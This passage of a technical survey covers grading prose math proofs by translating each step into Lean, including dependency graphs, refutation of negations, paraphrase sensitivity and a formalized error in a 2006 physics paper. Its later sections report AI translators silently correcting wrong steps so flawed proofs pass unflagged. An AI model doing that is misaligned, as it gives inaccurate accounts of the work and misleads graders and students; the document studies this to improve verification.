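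One attempt, by Hu and colleagues, improved accuracy only slightly, but its findings about individual sentences are more useful. Some sentences, such as "Make sure you see why this is the case", contain nothing to prove. Others rely on facts that have not yet been justified, as in a solution that uses the inverse of 7 modulo 50 a sentence before it explains why the inverse exists. When Hu and colleagues edited 100 number theory solutions by hand to remove such problems, the share that passed completely rose from 6 to 12 per cent.

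Later systems therefore have a model work out the structure of the proof before anything goes to Lean. *ProofFlow* (Cabral, Do and colleagues, 2025) builds a dependency graph with a node for each condition, definition and claim, and an arrow from each item to the claims that rely on it. *Formally Verified AI Co-Reasoning* (Mehta, Lu and colleagues), a case study presented at an ICML 2026 workshop, describes a similar pipeline without a graph but with an explicit final assembly. This pipeline is part of LeanTutor, a system from the University of California, Berkeley, that gives students feedback on proofs they write in prose. Combined into a grading procedure, the two designs work as follows.

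1. State the theorem in Lean, or take a statement that a person has approved.
2. Split the prose into steps. A model labels each piece as a condition of the theorem, a definition, an intermediate claim or the final claim.
3. Build the graph. For every claim, the model lists the items that the prose uses to justify it and draws an arrow from each. It also rewrites the claim as a sentence that makes sense on its own.
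4. Test the graph with a program. No claim may rely on a later one, the arrows may not form a circle, and every node except a final claim needs an arrow leaving it. If the test fails, the model tries again.
5. Write one Lean lemma per claim. The items with arrows into the claim become hypotheses, the claim becomes the conclusion, and the proof is `sorry`. Lean's error messages go back to the model until the lemma compiles.
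6. Compare each lemma with its sentence. ProofFlow uses the LeanScorer method and its threshold of 0.6.
7. Give each faithful lemma to a prover. If the prover finds no proof, it tries to prove the negation.
8. Assemble the file. A model proves the theorem by applying the lemmas in order, and the kernel checks the result.
9. Combine the results. The written proof passes if every lemma is faithful and proved and the assembled file passes the check. It fails at a particular step if the prover refutes a faithful lemma. Every other outcome is inconclusive.

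The test for circles matters because a prover could otherwise derive A from B and B from A, and both lemmas would count as proved though neither had been established. Stages 5 and 7 are separate because a model that states and proves a lemma in one go can change the statement until it is provable. *Efficient Test-Time Optimization for Multi-Agent Proof Autoformalization* (2026) rules this out with a prompt that requires exactly one lemma per step, with earlier steps appearing only as hypotheses and a bare `sorry` as the proof.

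In the running example, the graph has three nodes: the condition that x is real, the claim x² ≥ x, and the final claim, which relies on x² ≥ x. The two claims become lemmas.

```lean
lemma step_one (x : ℝ) : x ^ 2 ≥ x := by sorry

lemma step_two (x : ℝ) (h : x ^ 2 ≥ x) : x ^ 2 + 1 > x := by linarith

theorem claim_from_steps (x : ℝ) : x ^ 2 + 1 > x :=
  step_two x (step_one x)
```

The faulty step is now a separate lemma, and the prover can refute it with x = 1/2. `step_two` is correct, so the procedure rejects the proof and locates the error in the first half of the sentence.

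The verdict has to depend on every lemma, not only the final theorem, because the model that assembles the file could skip both lemmas and prove the theorem by completing the square.

The check also depends on the labels from stage 2. If the model labels "x² ≥ x for every real x" as a known fact, this false claim becomes a hypothesis that needs no proof. Guo, Kothari and colleagues (2026) saw one wrong student step pass this way in *LeanSide*, the successor to LeanTutor. Assembling the steps into a proof of a fixed theorem gives some protection, because the theorem doesn't include the false hypothesis.

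Rewriting a claim to stand on its own can also change its meaning. In one solution from ProofFlow's test set, the words "we get" introduce the equation (r√3/2)² + (r/2 − 1)² = 1, which for positive r holds only at r = 1. The equation is false as a statement about every r, and ProofFlow reported an error in the written solution.

If a system requires every step to pass, it is more likely to reject a correct proof the longer the proof is. A system that recognises each correct step 95 per cent of the time, with independent errors, passes a correct eight-step proof only 66 per cent of the time. LeanSide showed the same effect in a linear algebra course. It wrongly failed 40 (4 per cent) of the 1,020 correct steps it had translated faithfully, but it reported an error in 11 (20 per cent) of 56 fully correct proofs and called another four incomplete.

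### Which premises a step may use

StepProof lets each step use everything before it, while ProofFlow allows only the premises that the dependency graph lists for that step. Suppose a proof has already established x > 3 and then says "since x > 2, we have x² > 9". The conclusion is true, but it doesn't follow from x > 2, as x = 2.5 shows. StepProof can still prove the step using x > 3, but ProofFlow can't if the graph lists only x > 2 as a premise.

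```lean
lemma all_earlier (x : ℝ) (h₁ : x > 3) (h₂ : x > 2) : x ^ 2 > 9 := by nlinarith

lemma as_written (x : ℝ) (h₂ : x > 2) : x ^ 2 > 9 := by sorry
```

The prover accepts the bad inference when all earlier facts are available, because it uses x > 3. Allowing only the stated premise makes the lemma false, which exposes the error.

Cabral and colleagues found such detours in practice. One written proof shows that the square of an odd number n leaves remainder 1 on division by 8. It starts from n = 2k + 1, expands n² to 4k² + 4k + 1, and factors this as 4k(k + 1) + 1. Without the graph, the prover derived the factored form directly from n = 2k + 1, so the rest of the proof did not use the expansion. The detour did no harm here, but the formal proof tests a different inference from the written one.

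The strict rule can also turn a correct step into an unprovable lemma, because people often leave a premise unstated and the model may overlook it when it builds the graph. For example, "Since 2d = 6, the fifth term is 17" is correct when the first term is known to be 5, but the lemma can't be proved if the graph doesn't include the first term.

A false step can make later steps look better than they are. In `step_two` the hypothesis concerns one particular x, which is harmless. If the translator had written it in its general form, `∀ y : ℝ, y ^ 2 ≥ y`, the hypothesis would be false, and a prover can derive anything from a false hypothesis. Every later lemma that used it would then be provable, however bad the written reasoning. A grade based on the share of proved steps is therefore too high for a proof that goes wrong early. LeanSide gives each claim only the problem's hypotheses and earlier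 declarations, such as "let M be the largest entry". This avoids relying on earlier false claims, but the prover may have to redo much of the argument to prove a late claim.

Cabral and colleagues tested their design on 184 undergraduate theorems with proofs, with 8.4 nodes per proof on average. Their combined measure, ProofScore, is

(1/n) · Σ fᵢ · cᵢ · dᵢ,

where n is the number of nodes. For node i, fᵢ is the faithfulness score between 0 and 1, cᵢ is 1 if the finished Lean code compiles and 0 otherwise, and dᵢ is 1 if the node has the right premises and 0 otherwise. The table gives the results with the stronger models and up to five corrections at each stage.

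| Design | Proofs in which all code compiled (%) | ProofScore |
|---|---|---|
| Whole proof | 14.1 | 0.123 |
| Step by step, in the manner of StepProof | 0.5 | 0.072 |
| Lemmas, all earlier steps as premises | 35.3 | 0.417 |
| Lemmas, premises from the graph | 37.5 | 0.545 |

These scores favour ProofFlow in several ways. It is scored node by node, while a whole-proof translation scores zero if it has a single compilation error. Its lemmas went to models trained for Lean, whereas the two older designs used a general commercial model. When the pipeline enforces the graph, it also sets dᵢ to 1 for every node, although the graph was built by a model and may contain errors. The last two rows are the fairest comparison because they differ only in the premises. In those rows, the graph raised the share of steps with a compiling proof from 68.1 to 74.2 per cent but barely changed the share of complete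 proofs.

ProofScore measures the quality of the translation, not the correctness of the proof. A perfect translation of the faulty proof about x² + 1 would score 2/3, because the condition and the final claim succeed but `step_one` fails.

Stating the steps in Lean was the hardest part. With the dependency graph, 93.9 per cent of the step statements compiled, but 38.9 per cent of all steps failed for reasons Cabral and colleagues attributed to the translation, mostly because the Lean didn't match the prose. The prover refuted 2.2 per cent of the steps and could neither prove nor refute another 5.6 per cent. The remaining 53.3 per cent succeeded.

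### How fine the steps should be

Granularity is the amount of reasoning that one step covers. In an example from *ProofFlow*, a writer can treat 1 + 13 + 5 = 14 + 5 = 19 as one step or two, so Cabral and colleagues accept more than one graph for the same proof. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) explains that prose proofs leave out trivial algebra and elementary deductions to stay readable. Lean needs these details, so the prover has to supply them, and its strength determines which proofs pass.

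With a weak prover, correct steps fail because it can't fill ordinary gaps, while a strong prover fills gaps that the writer should have filled. For example, the one-line proof "x² + 1 > x, obviously" contains only one claim, the theorem itself. The theorem therefore becomes the single lemma, and `nlinarith` proves it with the completed square. The answer passes all nine stages although it contains no argument. A stronger prover thus makes grading more lenient for the same proofs.

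*LeanTutor* (2025) named granularity as an open problem, and Mehta and colleagues tried to measure it. They took 100 student proofs, ten for each of ten homework problems in an advanced linear algebra course, and compared the steps in the students' proofs with the steps in the Lean files. Two ratios describe the match:

- Information preservation is the share of the student's steps that have a counterpart in Lean.
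- Non-dilution is the share of the Lean steps that have a counterpart in the student's proof.

A model finds counterparts by translating each Lean step back into ordinary language and judging whether it makes the same claim as one of the student's steps. In the running example, a Lean file with both lemmas scores 1 on both measures. The file that uses only the completed square preserves one of the two written claims, so its information preservation is 0.5, but its non-dilution is still 1. The ratios can therefore reveal a missing step even when Lean accepts the proof without it. Mehta and colleagues computed them for three definitions of a Lean step.

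| What counts as a Lean step | Information preservation | Non-dilution |
|---|---|---|
| Lemmas and theorems | 0.719 | 0.793 |
| Sub-claims introduced by `have` | 0.763 | 0.405 |
| Goals between tactics | 0.410 | 0.104 |

Lemmas match the students' steps best overall. Sub-claims capture slightly more of what students wrote, but more than half of them have no counterpart in the prose. The goals between tactics score lowest on both measures, which contradicts Mehta and colleagues' conclusion that finer units capture more content. Even the lemmas miss more than a quarter of the students' steps. Part of this shortfall is probably an artefact, because a sentence such as "let M be the largest entry" counts as a student step but becomes a definition in Lean, not a lemma.

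Mehta and colleagues use the marking scheme to catch large jumps. If the Lean proof of one student claim covers two or more items of the scheme, a granularity detector marks the claim as a jump and withholds credit. They tested this on 50 submissions to a single problem, which people had graded on seven items. The system agreed with the human grades 62.1 per cent of the time with the detector and 57.1 per cent without it, mainly because the detector reduced undeserved credit. This gain comes from only one problem, and the system still disagreed with the graders almost four times in ten. The study doesn't report how often two human graders agree, so it is hard to say how much of that disagreement comes from errors by the system.

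LeanSide builds the marking scheme into the prover through a library of "rubric lemmas" for items that students must justify and supporting lemmas for reasoning that the course lets them skip. If the proof of one step uses more than one rubric lemma, the student sees a warning about a large jump. If the final assembly needs more than two rubric lemmas, the system treats the whole proof as incomplete.

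This makes the standard explicit, but it narrows what the prover can do. Some correct steps failed because they belonged to an unusual solution that the library didn't cover. Guo and colleagues found that only 61 of 97 error messages about single steps described the student's mistake. The others usually pointed to a smaller obligation within the step that the student had never thought of as a separate claim.

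Experts have to write a marking scheme for each problem, and a new theorem doesn't have one. The checklist in *AIProver* instead compares the Lean proof with the written proof. Each intermediate lemma in the prose must appear in Lean, and the main proof must use it where the prose does. Automated tactics such as `simp` and `linarith` may finish a step only if the written proof also treats that step as routine. A library theorem that already states the result may not replace its proof. These rules would reject a Lean proof that completes the square where the written proof uses x² ≥ x. They don't settle whether a reader should accept a one-line "obviously" proof, which treats the whole theorem as routine, so a person or a model judge has to decide.

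## When the check fails: wrong proof or failed translation

A failed check has many possible causes, so a grader who counts every rejection as a wrong proof will penalize some correct ones. Some failures come with evidence that the written proof is not at fault, but others look the same as failures caused by a real mistake in it.

### How a correct proof can fail

| Cause | What the grader sees |
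|---|---|
| The translator writes invalid Lean | A compiler error, such as an unknown name or a mismatched type |
| The translator gets a premise wrong | A lemma that compiles but that the prover can't prove, or even refutes |
| Mathlib lacks a definition | An unknown name, or a definition that the translator made up |
| The written step is too vague to state | No lemma for the step, or a different lemma on each attempt |
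| The prover is too weak | A lemma that compiles and keeps its `sorry` |
| The check hits a time limit | A timeout message |

A false step in the written proof also compiles with its `sorry` left unproved, so it is easy to confuse with a mistranslated premise or a weak prover. An unknown-name error is much less ambiguous because it shows that Lean failed before checking the mathematics.

Vague steps are harder to recognise because Lean does not flag them. For example, "The other case is similar" contains no claim until someone decides what the other case is. Guo and colleagues designed LeanSide to highlight such ambiguous references and show the student the meaning it assigned to them.

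*Sorries Are Not the Hard Part* (Ilin and Nugent, 2026) describes problems with both missing definitions and time limits. Ilin and Nugent had Claude Code, a programming agent, formalize a textbook proof of Grothendieck's vanishing theorem, a standard result in algebraic geometry. Mathlib had every definition in the statement but lacked several that the proof needed, so the agent wrote its own. The proofs then ran into Lean's limit on "heartbeats", a measure of computing work that doesn't depend on machine speed. The agent raised the limit from 200,000 to as much as 12.8 million. When it removed the increases, the number of `sorry`s rose from 3 to 24, and it recovered partly by splitting large proofs into smaller lemmas. The textbook argument hadn't changed, so the extra gaps came only from the limit on computing work.

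A `sorry` that remains after many attempts can also be a sign of a bad Lean statement. In *AI4SLT* (2026), a formalization of statistical learning theory, the AI agent missed three false statements through several rounds of review. One of them bounded an integral above by a rectangle although the function was not monotone. The agent kept reporting a `sorry` and proposing larger and larger rewrites of the proof until a person constructed counterexamples. *AI4SLT* recommends rechecking the statement when a `sorry` persists.

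### Proved, refuted or inconclusive

A prover can do more with a difficult lemma than keep trying to prove it. It can also try to prove the negation, which gives three possible verdicts:

- proved, if the kernel accepts a proof of the lemma;
- refuted, if the kernel accepts a proof of its negation;
- inconclusive, if the prover finds neither.

The negation has to cover the whole lemma, including its hypotheses. The lemma `step_one` states that x² ≥ x for every real x, so its negation is that x² < x for some real x. The statement that x² < x for every real x is different, and also false. To prove the negation, the prover only has to supply one number with x² < x. If a lemma has hypotheses, the number must satisfy them too. For example, a counterexample to "if x > 2, then x² > 9" must be greater than 2 and have a square of at most 9.

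```lean
example : ∃ x : ℝ, x ^ 2 < x := ⟨1 / 2, by norm_num⟩

example : ∃ x : ℝ, x > 2 ∧ ¬ x ^ 2 > 9 := ⟨5 / 2, by norm_num, by norm_num⟩
```

In each line the prover names a counterexample, and `norm_num` checks the arithmetic. The first line refutes `step_one` at x = 1/2.

The three verdicts come from work on logic puzzles as well as mathematics. *LeanReasoner* (2024) instructs a model to answer "True" if it can prove a translated claim, "False" if it can prove the negation and "Unknown" if it can do neither. *VeriLogic* (2026) sets up both the claim and its negation as targets to prove. In one of its puzzles, the claim is that Elian has bad taste. The rules imply that he has good taste and that he can't have both good and bad taste, so Lean proves the negation.

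"Unknown" can be the right answer to such a puzzle, because the rules may leave a question open. In ordinary mathematics, nearly every lemma can be either proved or refuted, so an inconclusive verdict usually means that the search ended before finding a proof or a refutation. *Goedel-Prover-V2* (2025), a model trained to write Lean proofs, therefore tries to disprove statements it can't prove.

A model's opinion that a lemma is false is weaker evidence than a refutation, and the pipeline in *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science* (2026) distinguishes the two. Its proving agents report PROVED, PARTIAL (some goals closed, others open) or FALSE. A FALSE report means only that an agent found evidence against the lemma. When the proof search stalls, for instance because several agents report FALSE, the pipeline looks for a counterexample and tries to prove the lemma's negation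 in Lean.

Many faulty steps cannot be refuted because they are true but unjustified. For example, a proof might include the step "since n is odd, n² − 1 is divisible by 8" without giving the argument. The claim is still true, so the prover will either prove it or, if it is too weak, leave it inconclusive.

### Why the translation has to be faithful

A refutation applies to the Lean lemma, so it counts against the written proof only if the lemma says what the prose says. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* includes a suitable example. The problem asks for all positive integers k and n such that 7ᵏ − 3ⁿ divides k⁴ + n², and the answer is k = 2, n = 4. The Lean version uses natural numbers, which have no negative values, so Lean rounds any negative difference up to 0. This makes the correct answer a counterexample to the Lean theorem:

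```lean
example : ¬ ∀ k n : ℕ,
    (k > 0 ∧ n > 0 ∧ 7 ^ k - 3 ^ n ∣ k ^ 4 + n ^ 2) ↔ (k = 2 ∧ n = 4) := by
  intro h
  have bad := (h 2 4).mpr ⟨rfl, rfl⟩
  norm_num at bad
```

On paper, 7² − 3⁴ = −32, which divides 2⁴ + 4² = 32. In Lean, subtraction on natural numbers stops at 0, so the difference is 0, which doesn't divide 32. The kernel therefore accepts a proof that k = 2, n = 4 fails, although a student who gave that answer made no mistake.

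A grader can use the counterexample to help locate the fault by substituting it into the original sentence. At x = 1/2, the written claim x² ≥ x becomes 1/4 ≥ 1/2, so the prose is wrong. At k = 2, n = 4, the written claim holds but the Lean lemma fails, so the translation is wrong. The grader still has to read the sentence in context, because it may describe only one particular number, as the "we get" equation from ProofFlow's test set did.

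*FaithSieve* (2026) counts a formal result as strong evidence only if Lean has checked the individual step, not a larger target, and the Lean statement is faithful to that step. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) uses a similar safeguard without Lean. A model checks a rewritten version of a proof, and an audit then compares each reported error with the original solution. If the error comes only from the rewriting, the audit labels it a false alarm.

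### How much a failure should lower confidence

Bayes' rule shows how much a failed check should lower a grader's confidence in a proof. The numbers in this subsection are illustrative. Suppose that half of a model's proofs are correct, and that 60 per cent of the correct proofs and 5 per cent of the wrong ones pass the check. Of 200 proofs, 100 are correct and 100 are wrong.

- 65 proofs pass, of which 60 are correct. A pass means that the proof is correct with probability 60/65, or 92 per cent.
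- 135 proofs fail, of which 40 are correct. A failure still leaves a probability of 40/135, or 30 per cent.

In general, if p is the share of proofs that are correct, s the share of correct proofs that pass and w the share of wrong proofs that pass, the probability that a failed proof is correct is

p(1 − s) / (p(1 − s) + (1 − p)(1 − w)).

If a better translator raises s to 95 per cent and everything else stays the same, only 5 correct proofs fail alongside 95 wrong ones, so a proof that fails has a 5 per cent chance of being correct. For a proof that passes, the chance rises only from 92 to 95 per cent. Better translation therefore mostly helps a grader learn more from failures.

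What a failed check means also depends on how often the model that wrote the proofs is right. If 90 per cent of its proofs are correct and s is still 60 per cent, a proof that fails the check has a 79 per cent chance of being correct, so rejecting it would usually be a mistake.

Separating refuted proofs from inconclusive ones helps distinguish wrong proofs from correct ones that failed the check. Suppose that, among the 135 failures, the prover refutes a step in 30 of the 95 wrong proofs and, through a mistranslation, in 1 of the 40 correct ones. Then 1 of the 31 refuted proofs is correct (3 per cent), compared with 39 of the 104 inconclusive ones (38 per cent). A grader could reasonably reject the refuted proofs and send the inconclusive ones to a person or a model judge.

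### When a compiler error counts as a student's mistake

The tutoring system in *LeanTutor* (Patel et al.) does not separate wrong proofs from failed translations. It translates a proof one step at a time and compiles after each step. If Lean reports only unsolved goals, the system assumes that the step is correct and moves on. After any other error, it assumes that the student made a mistake. This includes "unknown tactic" errors, which students can't cause because they write in prose and only the translator chooses tactics.

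The test used 150 correct and 146 incorrect proofs about the arithmetic of natural numbers. The researchers wrote them all in the role of students, and made the incorrect ones by deleting one of the last three steps. The translator was GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024. A correct proof counted as a success only if every step was translated into the expected tactic or one that led to the same proof state. An incorrect proof counted as a success if every step before the error was translated correctly and the faulty step caused a compiler error. The table gives the success rates in per cent, with and without a reference solution in the prompt.

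| Condition | Single steps | Correct proofs | Incorrect proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step by step | 32.9 | 6.7 | 14.4 |
| Step by step, with reference solution | 56.8 | 18.0 | 30.1 |
| Whole proof | 28.2 | 10.7 | 13.0 |
| Whole proof, with reference solution | 51.8 | 26.7 | 21.9 |

A proof can compile without matching the expected tactics, so these figures are not pass rates. With the reference solution, 50 of the 150 whole-proof translations compiled to the end, although only 40 matched. The other 100 did not compile fully, even though the proofs were correct. If correct proofs passed at this rate, wrong proofs never passed, and half of all proofs were correct, a proof that failed the check would have a 40 per cent chance of being correct.

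The reference solution also favours students whose proofs resemble the instructor's. When a step's expected tactic did not appear in the reference, the model translated the step correctly only 32 per cent of the time. In 51 per cent of its errors, the model had copied a tactic from the reference. A correct proof that differs from the reference is therefore more likely to produce an error message that the system attributes to the student.

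Patel and colleagues acknowledge that compiler errors can come from the translation, but report that spot checks showed this was not a big problem. The table gives reason to doubt that, and their evaluation of the feedback can't settle the question because it covered only incorrect proofs that the system had translated successfully. The successor, LeanSide, handles this more carefully by marking each unverified claim in yellow and displaying its interpretation of the claim in ordinary language, so that a student can notice a misunderstanding.

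### Rewording a correct proof

If failures reflected only the mathematics, rewording the input would not affect them. *Characterizing Paraphrase-Induced Failures in Lean 4 Autoformalization* (Feng, Lou and Sharma, 2026) tested this on theorem statements, using 60 rules that change the wording but keep the meaning, such as replacing "if P then Q" with "whenever P, Q". The rules left all formulas unchanged. Repeated requests with identical text gave identical output, so any difference came from the rewording.

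The table shows results for undergraduate exercises from a corrected version of ProofNet. Each pair consists of the Lean translations of one statement before and after applying one rule. The last column is calculated from the others.

| Model | Pairs | Original compiled (%) | Reworded compiled (%) | Both compiled (%) | Compiled originals lost after rewording (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 299 | 11.7 | 11.4 | 9.7 | 17 |
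| o3 | 237 | 18.1 | 19.0 | 14.3 | 21 |
| o1 | 249 | 13.3 | 12.0 | 8.4 | 36 |
| o4-mini | 324 | 12.3 | 12.0 | 6.8 | 45 |

Rewording hardly changes the overall rates, because it fixes about as many translations as it breaks, but its effect on an individual statement is large. With o4-mini, nearly half of the translations that had compiled stopped compiling after a trivial edit.

Feng and colleagues also report that only 19 to 56 per cent of pairs were equivalent under the automatic test BEq+. That range is hard to reconcile with their other figures, because they count a pair as equivalent only if both translations compile, and both compiled for at most 21 per cent of any model's pairs. The compilation counts are safer evidence than the equivalence rates.

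Most failures were unrelated to the meaning of the theorem. On the undergraduate exercises, the most common compiler error was using a library name that doesn't exist, which accounted for 34 to 50 per cent of failures. For example, o1 correctly translated "if |G| = 132 then G is not simple" with `IsSimpleGroup`, but when the sentence was reworded as "|G| = 132 implies G is not simple", it wrote `SimpleGroup`, which Mathlib doesn't contain. On competition problems, invalid syntax and related errors were more common.

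Another example shows how hard it is to assign blame. The exercise is to prove that the remainders modulo n, for n > 1, don't form a group under multiplication. When the exercise was worded with "Prove that", o3 translated it as `¬ Nonempty (Group (ZMod n))`, which agrees with the reference translation. When it was worded with "We show that", o3 produced the statement that some remainder a has no b with a · b = 1. Feng and colleagues classify the change as an error because the new statement is weaker. But the first statement is false, because it means that the remainders don't form a group under any operation, and they do form one under addition. The second is true, with a = 0, and proving it is enough to solve the exercise. A correct solution would therefore fail a check against the reference translation but could pass one against the translation classified as an error.

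In *Evaluating Autoformalization Robustness via Semantically Similar Paraphrasing*, Moore and Shah (2025) had GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reword ProofNet statements, then translate both the original and reworded versions into Lean. Claude's translations compiled 37.5 per cent of the time from the original statements and 45.3 or 47.2 per cent of the time from the reworded ones, depending on which model had reworded them. GPT-4o mini's rate fell from 9.7 to about 7 per cent. Claude's rate may have risen because the models wrote the new prose from the Lean statements, which could have brought it closer to Lean's phrasing.

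Translation of whole proofs is just as sensitive to wording. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Proof Autoformalization in Lean 4*, Gui, Yang and Shi (2026) had two models rewrite correct theorems and proofs, either freely or as numbered steps. A translation succeeded if it compiled and a model judge found both the statement and the proof faithful. On miniF2F, ProofBridge succeeded on 21.3 per cent of the original proofs, 4.1 points more than Gemini 3.1 Pro, but Gemini was ahead on all four reworded versions. DeepSeek-Prover-V2's success rate rose from 1.2 to 12.7 per cent with one kind of rewording. Each model had only one attempt per proof, so chance explains part of the variation, but a smaller experiment with eight attempts per proof still found a small, consistent effect of style.

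Rewording and retrying is therefore an easy response to an inconclusive check, but it also gives wrong proofs more chances to pass. If each proof in the illustrative example gets three independent attempts and needs only one success, the share of correct proofs that pass rises from 60 to 94 per cent, and the share of wrong proofs that pass rises from 5 to 14 per cent. After three failures, the chance that the proof is correct is 7 per cent, compared with 30 per cent after one failure. After a pass, it is 87 per cent, compared with 92 per cent when only one attempt is allowed. Real attempts are not independent, because a problem such as a definition missing from Mathlib affects every attempt.

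### A published error in the two Higgs doublet model

Sometimes the written argument is at fault. Tooby-Smith (2026), in *Formalizing the stability of the two Higgs doublet model potential into Lean*, set out to add a standard result to Physlib, a Lean library for physics. The two Higgs doublet model extends the Standard Model of particle physics with a second set of Higgs fields. Its potential, a formula for the energy of the fields, has to be stable, which here means that its values never fall below some number c. A widely cited 2006 paper by Maniatis, von Manteuffel, Nachtmann and Nagel gave a simple test for stability, which Tooby-Smith chose partly because he expected it to be correct.

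The potential can be written as

V = K₀ · J₂(k) + K₀² · J₄(k),

where K₀ > 0 measures the size of the fields, k is a vector of length at most 1 that gives their direction, and J₂ and J₄ depend on the parameters of the model. The 2006 paper claimed that V is stable exactly when every k satisfies condition C: either J₄(k) > 0, or J₄(k) = 0 and J₂(k) ≥ 0.

Condition C guarantees a lower bound for each direction separately, but stability requires one lower bound for all directions. The same swap of quantifiers turned continuity into uniform continuity in an earlier example, and it changes the meaning here too.

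Tooby-Smith found parameters for which J₂(k) = k₂ and J₄(k) = (1 − k₁)². Condition C holds: J₄ is never negative, and it is zero only when k₁ = 1, which forces k₂ = 0 and so J₂ = 0. Now take k = (cos s, −sin s, 0) for a small angle s. The lowest value of V in that direction is −J₂²/(4J₄), which works out as

−sin² s / (4(1 − cos s)²).

At s = 0.2 this is about −25, and at s = 0.02 it is about −2,500. The values fall without limit as s approaches 0, so the potential is unstable.

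Several facts indicate that the error is in the 2006 paper, not the translation. Tooby-Smith proved in Lean that an unstable potential can satisfy condition C, whereas a failed attempt to prove the paper's claim would have been inconclusive. People wrote and checked the Lean definitions without extensive use of AI, and he used the same definitions to prove the correct parts of the 2006 argument, including that every stable potential satisfies condition C. The counterexample is also simple enough to check on paper. He did not formalize the paper's Theorem 1, but it restates condition C in another form, so it fails too.

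To his knowledge, this was the first non-trivial error found in a physics paper through formalization. He expects it to have little effect on later research because it concerns only potentials on the boundary between stable and unstable, and because many physicists consider only the quartic part of the potential, for which the 2006 conclusions still hold.

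## When a wrong proof passes: translations that repair errors and hide gaps

Lean exposed the error in the Higgs paper because Tooby-Smith's definitions reproduced the paper's false claim unchanged. Automatic translators often change such a claim into a true one. A silent correction is a translation that turns a wrong or incomplete step into a provable one without flagging the change. Lean accepts the corrected version, so the wrong proof passes the check.

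### Two repairs of the same faulty proof

The faulty proof that x² + 1 > x rests on the false step x² ≥ x. A translator can make the step provable by declaring x a natural number:

```lean
lemma step_one_nat (x : ℕ) : x ^ 2 ≥ x := Nat.le_self_pow (by norm_num) x

theorem claim_nat (x : ℕ) : x ^ 2 + 1 > x := by
  linarith [step_one_nat x]
```

The kernel accepts both halves of the written proof. A grader can block this repair by choosing the theorem statement in advance, because `step_one_nat` does not apply to real x and so can't help prove a theorem about real numbers.

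Fixing the theorem doesn't stop a translator from changing the argument:

```lean
theorem claim_repaired (x : ℝ) : x ^ 2 + 1 > x := by
  have step : x ^ 2 + 1 - x ≥ 3 / 4 := by
    nlinarith [sq_nonneg (x - 1 / 2)]
  linarith
```

The file still follows the outline of the written proof, with one intermediate claim and then the conclusion, but it uses the completed square in place of x² ≥ x. `comparator` would accept this file.

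Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, give an example with GPT-6 Astra Ultra. The theorem is that p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative for x ≥ −1. The written proof factors p(x) as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and relies on the claim that both factors are nonnegative. The correct factorization is (x − 1)²(x + 1). At x = 0 the wrong product is −1, although p(0) = 1. A user asked the model to write this argument as a Lean proof that compiles, and it returned a valid proof based on the correct factorization. One example doesn't show how often this happens. Measuring the rate requires many wrong steps whose errors are known beforehand.

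### Planting errors in correct steps

Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026), in *FaithformBench*, got such steps by corrupting correct ones. Their translators work on one step at a time and write a Lean theorem without a proof. The facts that the step relies on become hypotheses, and its claim becomes the conclusion. The paper distinguishes three kinds of unfaithful translation:

- Error induction turns a correct step into a false Lean statement.
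- Silent correction turns a wrong step into a true Lean statement.
- Semantic drift changes the meaning of the step but leaves it true or false as before.

If the tester knows whether each original step was right, a prover can detect error induction and silent correction without a reference translation. It can't detect semantic drift. For example, a program that wrote 0 = 0 for every correct step and 0 = 1 for every wrong one would get a perfect score.

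The steps come from ProcessBench, a set of 3,400 model-written solutions that people have marked for errors. Cornish and colleagues kept the 1,179 error-free solutions and had GPT-5.2 split them into dependency graphs. Dropping declarations such as "let x = 5" left 12,784 steps. GPT-5.2 wrote a second version of each step, with a small change meant to make it false but still plausible. Three model judges found that 97.8 per cent of these changes worked. People labelled 219 of the pairs and agreed with GPT-5.2's verdict on 95.9 per cent of them.

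DeepSeek-Prover-V2, in its 7-billion-parameter version, then tried to prove each translation and its negation. With N pairs of steps, the scores are:

- FNR (false negative rate) = correct steps whose translation the prover refuted / N
- FPR (false positive rate) = corrupted steps whose translation the prover proved / N
- AFFR (autoformalization failure rate) = attempts that gave no usable Lean statement / 2N
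- UFLB (unfaithfulness lower bound) = ½ FNR + ½ FPR + AFFR

FNR measures error induction and FPR measures silent correction. UFLB is the share of all 2N translations that are demonstrably unfaithful. It is a lower bound because it excludes drift and because a weak prover fails to settle some unfaithful translations.

The combined score, UFLB, can mislead a grader. In an invented example, translator A has an FNR of 2 per cent, an FPR of 30 per cent and an AFFR of 5 per cent, so its UFLB is 1 + 15 + 5 = 21 per cent. The corresponding rates for translator B are 8, 15 and 25 per cent, so its UFLB is 4 + 7.5 + 25 = 36.5 per cent. A scores much better overall, although it hides errors twice as often.

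Of the four specialized translators, Goedel-Formalizer-V2 had the best combined score, followed by StepFun-Formalizer, Kimina-Autoformalizer and Herald. It also had the highest rate of silently correcting wrong steps, most clearly on the three harder of the four datasets. Cornish and colleagues see a tension between preserving correct steps and preserving errors. Part of this tension may come from how they count, because a translator that produces no usable Lean can't silently correct an error. On the harder datasets, only Goedel-Formalizer-V2 produced usable Lean more than 90 per cent of the time.

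That explanation doesn't work for the general-purpose models. Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen Plus usually produced valid Lean more often than the specialized translators, and they silently corrected fewer errors. Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had better combined scores than Goedel-Formalizer-V2 on every dataset. But they had help from the prompt, which told them not to correct the user's mathematics and to expect Lean to reject false statements. Two of its three worked examples were false statements translated without correction. The experiment can't separate the prompt's effect from the models'.

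Cornish and colleagues also repeated the test on the specialized translators with errors made by fixed text rules, such as changing the last number in a step. The overall results barely changed, but the share of corrupted steps that Goedel-Formalizer-V2 turned into provable statements rose by 9 to 11 percentage points on the harder datasets. They think this is because cruder errors are easier to detect and fix. Some of the rise may instead come from text rules that leave a step true, as when "17 is odd" becomes "13 is odd".

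### What a silent correction looks like in Lean

The paper prints several of these translations. Four of them, slightly shortened, follow the wrong steps they came from:

```lean
-- "3^x = 5 for a real number x, so 3^(x+2) = 51" (the value is 45)
example (x : ℕ) (h : 3 ^ x = 5) : 3 ^ (x + 2) = 51 := by sorry

-- "n² + 5n + 4 factors as (n + 2)(n + 3)", used inside a fraction
example (n : ℕ) : 1 / (n ^ 2 + 5 * n + 4) = 1 / ((n + 2) * (n + 3)) := by sorry

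-- "The change is the amount paid plus the cost"
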